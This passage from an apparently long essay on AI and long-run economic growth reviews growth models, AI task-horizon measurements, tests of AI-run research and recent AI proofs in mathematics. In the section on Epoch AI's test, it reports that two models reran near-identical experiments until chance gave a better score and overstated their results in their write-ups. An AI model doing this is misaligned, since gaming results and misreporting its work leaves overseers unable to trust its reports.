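| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

Industry's date is so late because the model blends it very gradually with farming. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling only every 15 years or so, and he thought the economy was in the middle of a long transition towards doubling every 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year.

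He added an earlier mode, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Growth in the hunting mode was about 150 times faster. If the next mode brought a speed-up like any of these three, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At the slower rate, it would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson suggested that computers able to replace most human labour might start such a mode, and expected it to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

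Hanson counts only a handful of changes in human history as fundamental, and the transitions between long waves are not among them. Perez's five revolutions all fall within Hanson's industrial mode. Among AI's possible effects, a new mode would count as a step to faster steady growth, though an enormous one.

The forecast depends heavily on how the modes combine. A second model, which adds them together, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It requires an extra mode between farming and industry, and industry then doubles output every 15 years. The next doubling time could be from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson's summaries varied accordingly. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a range from one month to four years. In the final version, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in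 days.

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. Output rose 37-fold. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold rise, and his preferred model predicted only a 22-fold rise because it placed the industrial transition 40 years too late. The preferred model also implied that world output would double within about 13 years of 2000, but Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that the doubling took until 2019.

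The model is little help in predicting when the next mode will start. If each mode multiplies output by about as much as the previous human ones did, the next should have started in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120. The evidence for the hunting mode is also thin. Hanson used only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, and Roodman found an apparent mistake in the source of one of them. The area and population density in that source imply 9.65 million people, not half a million.

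### Growth that was faster than exponential

The same record can also be read as showing that growth has been speeding up all along. Tom Davidson, who later helped build the network model of automated research, examined this idea in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, within a few decades.

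Roodman turned the pattern into an equation:

growth rate of world output = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. When B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman added random shocks, to allow for events such as epidemics, and estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. The model's median estimate of when output reaches infinity is 2047. On Roodman's chart, even the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" around a straight line, and a long wave would be too small to see.

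Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either surge or collapse.

Davidson explains the pattern as a loop in which more ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% per person. AI could restore the loop by replacing the missing people. On this account, most of the period that long-wave theorists study falls between two periods of accelerating growth.

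The ancient data are a poor basis for so much theory. Roodman cites an uncertainty range for world population of plus or minus 100% in 10,000 BC, 75% in AD 1 and 25% in 1700. Income is even harder to estimate. For many early dates he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average world income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

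Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence of a steady acceleration before modern times. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition explains this at least as well as steady acceleration does. Some of the later debate was about whether growth had risen in exact proportion to the size of the economy, which would make B equal to 1. A reply to Garfinkel's post pointed out that the equation eventually leads to infinity for any B above zero, but this does not make the early data more reliable.

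Roodman's results also vary with the choice of data. Including three estimates from before 10,000 BC moves the median date of the explosion to 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the figures after 1950 are for every tenth year or every year. When Roodman ran the second version forward from one million BC, humanity had a 98% chance of never taking off, so either human history was very lucky or the equation leaves out something important.

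Recent growth has not followed the curve. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took 1,000 years to double after the year 0, about 100 years in the period ending in 1860, and only 15 in the period ending in 1975, but the next doubling took 20 years. An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that population would become infinite in November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed since the 1960s.

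Some economists doubt that growth is exponential. Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by a similar amount each year, not by a similar percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% after fifty years. The annual gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods in *Is Growth Additive?*. Additive growth of this kind would produce slowdowns between surges, as in long-wave theory, but the surges would be a century or more apart.

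Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was plausible, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers. In the expert survey he cites, every respondent was 90% confident that world growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and had not mentioned advanced AI.

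### Chains of S-curves

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google, thinks every technology follows an S-curve and levels off as its potential runs out, but helps to create a successor with a steeper curve (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). So he thinks technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns and traces it back to the Big Bang. He expects it to lead to a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, when human and machine intelligence merge.

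Such a chain would prevent exhaustion from stopping progress, but it would not necessarily raise the growth rate. Suppose each S-curve doubles output and a new one begins every 35 years. Each adds more output than the last, yet growth still averages only 2% a year. As with overlapping revolutions, growth would accelerate only if the S-curves came closer together or each multiplied output by a larger factor. Perez's revolutions have not come steadily closer together.

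The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that the supposed exponential is the middle of one larger S-curve. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about when growth will level off. Early data cannot show who is right, because an S-curve's growth rate is proportional to the room left below its ceiling, so a technology at 10% of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate. In 2005 Modis himself fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stop at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

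In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI by fitting the sum of three S-curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023.

| Wave of AI | Year of fastest growth | Approximate period | Systems added by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 1950–65 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 1967–2020 | 63 |
| Third (deep learning) | 2024 | 2009–40 | 1,665 |

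The fit accounts for 99.96% of the variation, compared with 94.5% for a single exponential curve. A separate count of AI papers from 2008 to 2023 also gave a midpoint in 2024. Jin and colleagues conclude that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental theoretical breakthrough, and that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

That conclusion follows largely from the choice of curve. Every S-curve has a ceiling, and a model with only three curves cannot forecast a fourth wave. The data also stop before the third curve's midpoint, so they contain none of the predicted slowdown. A curve can fit past data closely and still be badly wrong about a ceiling that no one has approached. For papers on language processing, the same method put the fastest growth in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Counts of systems or papers also do not measure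 how capable AI is or how much research it can do.

The fitted curves also look much like the chain Kurzweil describes, since they overlap and each is taller than the last. Whether the chain continues depends on the next breakthrough, which Jin and colleagues leave outside their model. They expect people to find it before the third wave ends, as they did twice before, and do not consider whether AI could find it sooner.

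### Forecasting from a handful of cases

Five technological revolutions have only four intervals between them. If these were random draws from a bell curve, the next interval would have a 90% chance of falling between about 15 and 85 years, which means the sixth revolution could start as early as 1986 or as late as 2056. A revolution that AI set off in 2030 and one that people started without AI in 2050 would both fall within that range, so the date alone could not show that AI had changed the rhythm.

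Hanson's three growth modes include only two speed-ups. The same calculation, applied to the logarithms of the speed-ups in his preferred model, gives a 90% range for the next doubling time of about 16 hours to seven and a half months. That range holds only if there is another speed-up, which two earlier ones cannot establish. Grinin and colleagues have even less evidence, because no production principle with long waves has yet been followed by one without them.

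More precise data on the distant past would narrow these ranges only a little, since the number of cases would stay the same. The choice of curve matters more, because Hanson's modes, Roodman's smooth acceleration and Philippon's occasional breaks all describe much the same history but imply very different futures. Choosing between them requires a reason to think that whatever drove past growth will continue, stop or be replaced. Davidson's account at least offers a reason that people can check, because it predicts faster growth only if AI can replace human labour in research and production.

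Fisher and Severini direct a similar criticism at people who consider a transformation by AI inevitable. To call it inevitable, these people must be sure that machines can be truly intelligent, that long-run historical patterns will persist, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini argue that these beliefs rest on a view of history more than on technical knowledge, so expertise in AI does not settle them. Their argument weakens claims of certainty but does not show that a break with the past is unlikely. It applies equally to people who are sure that AI will follow the path of earlier technological revolutions.

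Expert surveys do not fully avoid this problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's extrapolations and relied on surveys of researchers instead. But Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run, and that people who expect human-level AI may be more likely to attend such conferences and answer such questions.

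Belief in a coming transformation can also help bring it about. If companies and governments think that human-level AI is inevitable and that whoever builds it first will gain a great advantage, they have a strong reason to race. They then put money and computing power into AI partly because of the forecasts. No curve fitted to past output includes this effect.

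## What AI-run research had shown by late 2026

Forecasts of faster growth assume that AI can do the work of researchers, and by late 2026 there was direct evidence on this. AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics but had failed at fairly ordinary projects in AI research.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%.

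In March 2025, the best models had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time horizon had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, by about autumn 2028 models would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a full working year.

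The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early part of the trend made progress look faster than it was.

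Horizons also appear to be much shorter on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes. Part of this gap may come from impossible tasks, which METR can keep out of a test but which come up at work.

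METR's latest update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Two attempts at original AI research

A horizon of 27 hours does not show that AI can come up with something new. The research group Epoch AI tested this with a training technique that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours on AI chips to each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to find a technique of their own. Neither model had seen the paper on the human technique, and neither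 had internet access.

Sol's method produced 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models still did not match the human technique, though they had probably seen it in their training data, so the models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

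This was a demanding comparison because Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have found nothing, and the comparison covers only one invention.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

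The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help. Nine of the 11 experts who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

According to the logs, one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents added caveats to their papers rather than changing the research.

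Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The researchers also included Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology. Still, the rejections were not close, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

These agents could refine technologies but not make breakthroughs, to use the distinction from the models with exhaustible technologies. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that refinement may be enough, because AI advances mostly through "meat and potatoes" engineering, in which people enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. In one test of this kind, AI models try to speed up a small training program. Their average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.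 Clark thinks there is a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

Even if Clark is right about that, the long waves could continue. As in those models, AI that only refined existing methods would bring a burst of progress followed by a slump. The length of the burst would depend on how much today's AI methods can still be refined. Kirgis and his co-authors add that nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of those companies' progress depends on open-ended research.

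### Faster progress inside the AI companies

A team from METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team looked at staffing, computing power, surveys and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

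The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check it properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

Doubling the pace is a modest gain given how much of the work AI was already doing. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If coding had been the whole job, automating 80% of it could have made research five times as fast. One would expect a smaller gain if choosing experiments and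 waiting for their results are weak links. But the share of work AI did with only high-level supervision rose so quickly that an estimate from October 2026 could soon be out of date.

Self-improvement through software also requires that better algorithms, not just bigger computers, make AI more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence for this in December when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

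This weakens one objection to the estimates of r, the return to research effort, which was that larger computers might have produced much of the progress credited to research. Experiments still require computers, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The statement also covers years in which people did most of the inventing, so it shows that algorithms matter but not that AI can discover them.

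Cunningham and colleagues note that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026. Over this longer period, efficiency doubled about every nine months, half as fast as the 4.5-month doubling that Chan and his co-authors use. The two figures measure different things, because the nine-month figure excludes gains from training a model further after it has learned to predict text.

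### New proofs in mathematics and computer science

AI's results in mathematics are much harder to describe as refinement. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002 to explain why computer scientists had stopped making progress on many optimisation problems. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A well-known algorithm always gets within about 12% of the best split. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, which means no fast method exists unless a huge class of other hard problems also has fast solutions.

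In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs when OpenAI released them. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had certified the one for Unique Games, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. In messages that Aaronson reprinted, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those specialists had been using. People had posed the question and built the theory around it, and their main task afterwards was to understand the answer.

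A second result shows the same division of labour on a smaller scale. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the number of possible links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on 23 November. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify.

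The Unique Games proof and the spanning-tree method are major intellectual achievements with little direct economic value. The proof establishes a limit on what algorithms can do. The method replaces others already so close to the ideal speed that a network company would not notice the difference.

Matrix multiplication matters more to the economy because it takes up most of AI systems' computing time. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and mathematicians kept lowering the exponent for more than fifty years. OpenAI's October results lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. Aaronson reports that on 24 November OpenAI proved the exponent cannot go lower. Methods with very low exponents have usually been faster only for tables far larger than anyone uses, so the practical gain may be small.

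But the sequence is a clear example of exhaustion. In seven weeks AI made the last possible improvement in the exponent and proved that it was the last. The speed of the research ended this line of progress sooner. Engineers can still speed up matrix multiplication in other ways, such as by building better chips. People had set all the problems described here decades earlier, and to keep growth going, AI would also have to find new ones worth solving.

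AI researchers may also duplicate each other's work. On 23 November, Anthropic proved the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the most famous open problem in computer science, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The second proof added much less than the first. Millions of automated researchers with similar training might often choose the same problems, and useful research effort would then grow by less than their number suggests.

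### Whether the success carries over to drugs and machines

In mathematics, a correct answer can be checked with certainty and little effort. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A computer can check a proof of that length, though no person could read it all.

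An AI system that is usually wrong can still be useful if its ideas are cheap to check. Suppose one in a thousand of its ideas is right. If checking an idea costs a cent, finding a good one costs about $10. If each check is a laboratory test that costs $10,000, finding a good idea costs about $10 million, and more if the tests are sometimes wrong. To do as well in the laboratory as in mathematics, AI would have to make far fewer mistakes or predict the results of experiments without running them.

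AI also learns better when its work is easy to check. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can recognise success. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration. Chan and his co-authors expect conditions to be fairly favourable in AI research itself, because agents can quickly test a change to a program, while biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback.

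Materials and machines fall in between. Engineers can simulate the airflow over a wing accurately enough to reject most bad designs before building anything, but they are much less able to simulate how a battery will age over ten years or how a drug will affect a whole body. AI should therefore speed up research most where good simulations exist, and the speedup could spread to other fields if AI made better simulations. That spread would be slow at first, because people have to compare a new simulation with real results before they can trust it.

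Slow testing would matter even if AI's ideas were good. If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses and write up results but does not speed up laboratory work, testing becomes the bottleneck. Untested hypotheses then pile up without improving any product.

Even if testing kept up, AI that only saved scientists time would do little for growth. Suppose it saved every scientist one day in a five-day week, and they spent that day on more of the same work. Research effort would rise by 25%. With a β of 3, that one-time increase would eventually make the stock of ideas only about 8% larger than it would otherwise be.

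### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

If AI were about to push growth outside its historical range, economic statistics should show some early signs. The economist William Nordhaus worked out what they would be in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, first circulated in 2015). Whether growth would accelerate depends mainly on how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all labour. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, businesses respond to cheaper computers by buying so many more that computers take up a larger share of their spending. Capital's share of income then climbs towards 100%, labour no longer limits output, and growth keeps accelerating. If the elasticity is below 1, weak links hold growth back, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

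Nordhaus tested this in several ways on American data. An economy heading for a singularity should have rising productivity growth and rising wage growth, because each worker would have more and more capital. Capital should earn a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Most of the tests were negative. The two shares were rising, but so slowly that the economy would have needed about another century to reach a singularity.

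More recent figures don't change that result much. If capital's share of income in American private business kept rising as fast as it did between 2000 and 2023 in Jones and Tonetti's data, it would reach 80% around 2120. But the share that goes to owners of computing equipment has fallen since the late 1990s, so something other than computers must account for the rise. Market power and the price of land are possible causes, and neither would make growth explode. The data also end in 2023, so they cover almost none of the AI boom.

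Investment has changed far more. Chan and his co-authors note that AI companies are deploying more capital, relative to American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The roughly $750 billion that four companies were due to spend on data centres in 2025 and 2026 comes to a little over 1% of American GDP a year, though some of those centres are being built abroad. Long-wave theory also predicts heavy investment, since every installation period in Perez's scheme includes a mania. Building data centres raises GDP during construction even if they turn out to have little use, so neither high investment nor a few years of strong GDP growth would be evidence of a break from the long-wave pattern.

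Some other readings would be more informative.

| Reading | Investment boom inside a wave | Break with the waves |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rises for about a decade, then falls back | Passes earlier peaks and keeps rising |
| Computing's share of income | Rises while chips are scarce, falls once they are cheap | Rises even as computing gets cheaper |
| Wage growth | Returns to normal when the boom ends | Keeps rising, if Nordhaus's model is right |
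| New drugs and materials | Need ever more spending for each success | Need less spending for each success |

Productivity growth from AI can be compared with the computer boom of the 1990s. Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and by about half that in the following 15 years. A similar decade in the 2030s would fit an ordinary wave. Fast growth in a single sector would not show that the waves had ended either, because American manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s and the waves continued.

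A modest acceleration in productivity growth would also take a long time to confirm, because growth in a single year typically differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points. An increase from 2% to 3% would take roughly nine years of data to distinguish from chance, while a jump to 5% would be visible within a year or two.

Computing's share of income might give an earlier answer if economists look at it together with prices. A chip shortage raises prices and chipmakers' earnings, which can happen in any boom. If the share rises while the price of a given amount of computing falls, businesses must be finding new uses for computers faster than the old uses lose value. That is the condition in Nordhaus's model, and it did not hold in the quarter-century after the internet boom.

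Research spending per approved drug would be the most direct measure of whether automated research works outside computing, but also the slowest. It rose between 2000 and 2018, so a lasting fall would reverse the trend. Because clinical trials take years, even a great improvement in AI drug discovery in 2026 would not show up in approvals until the 2030s.
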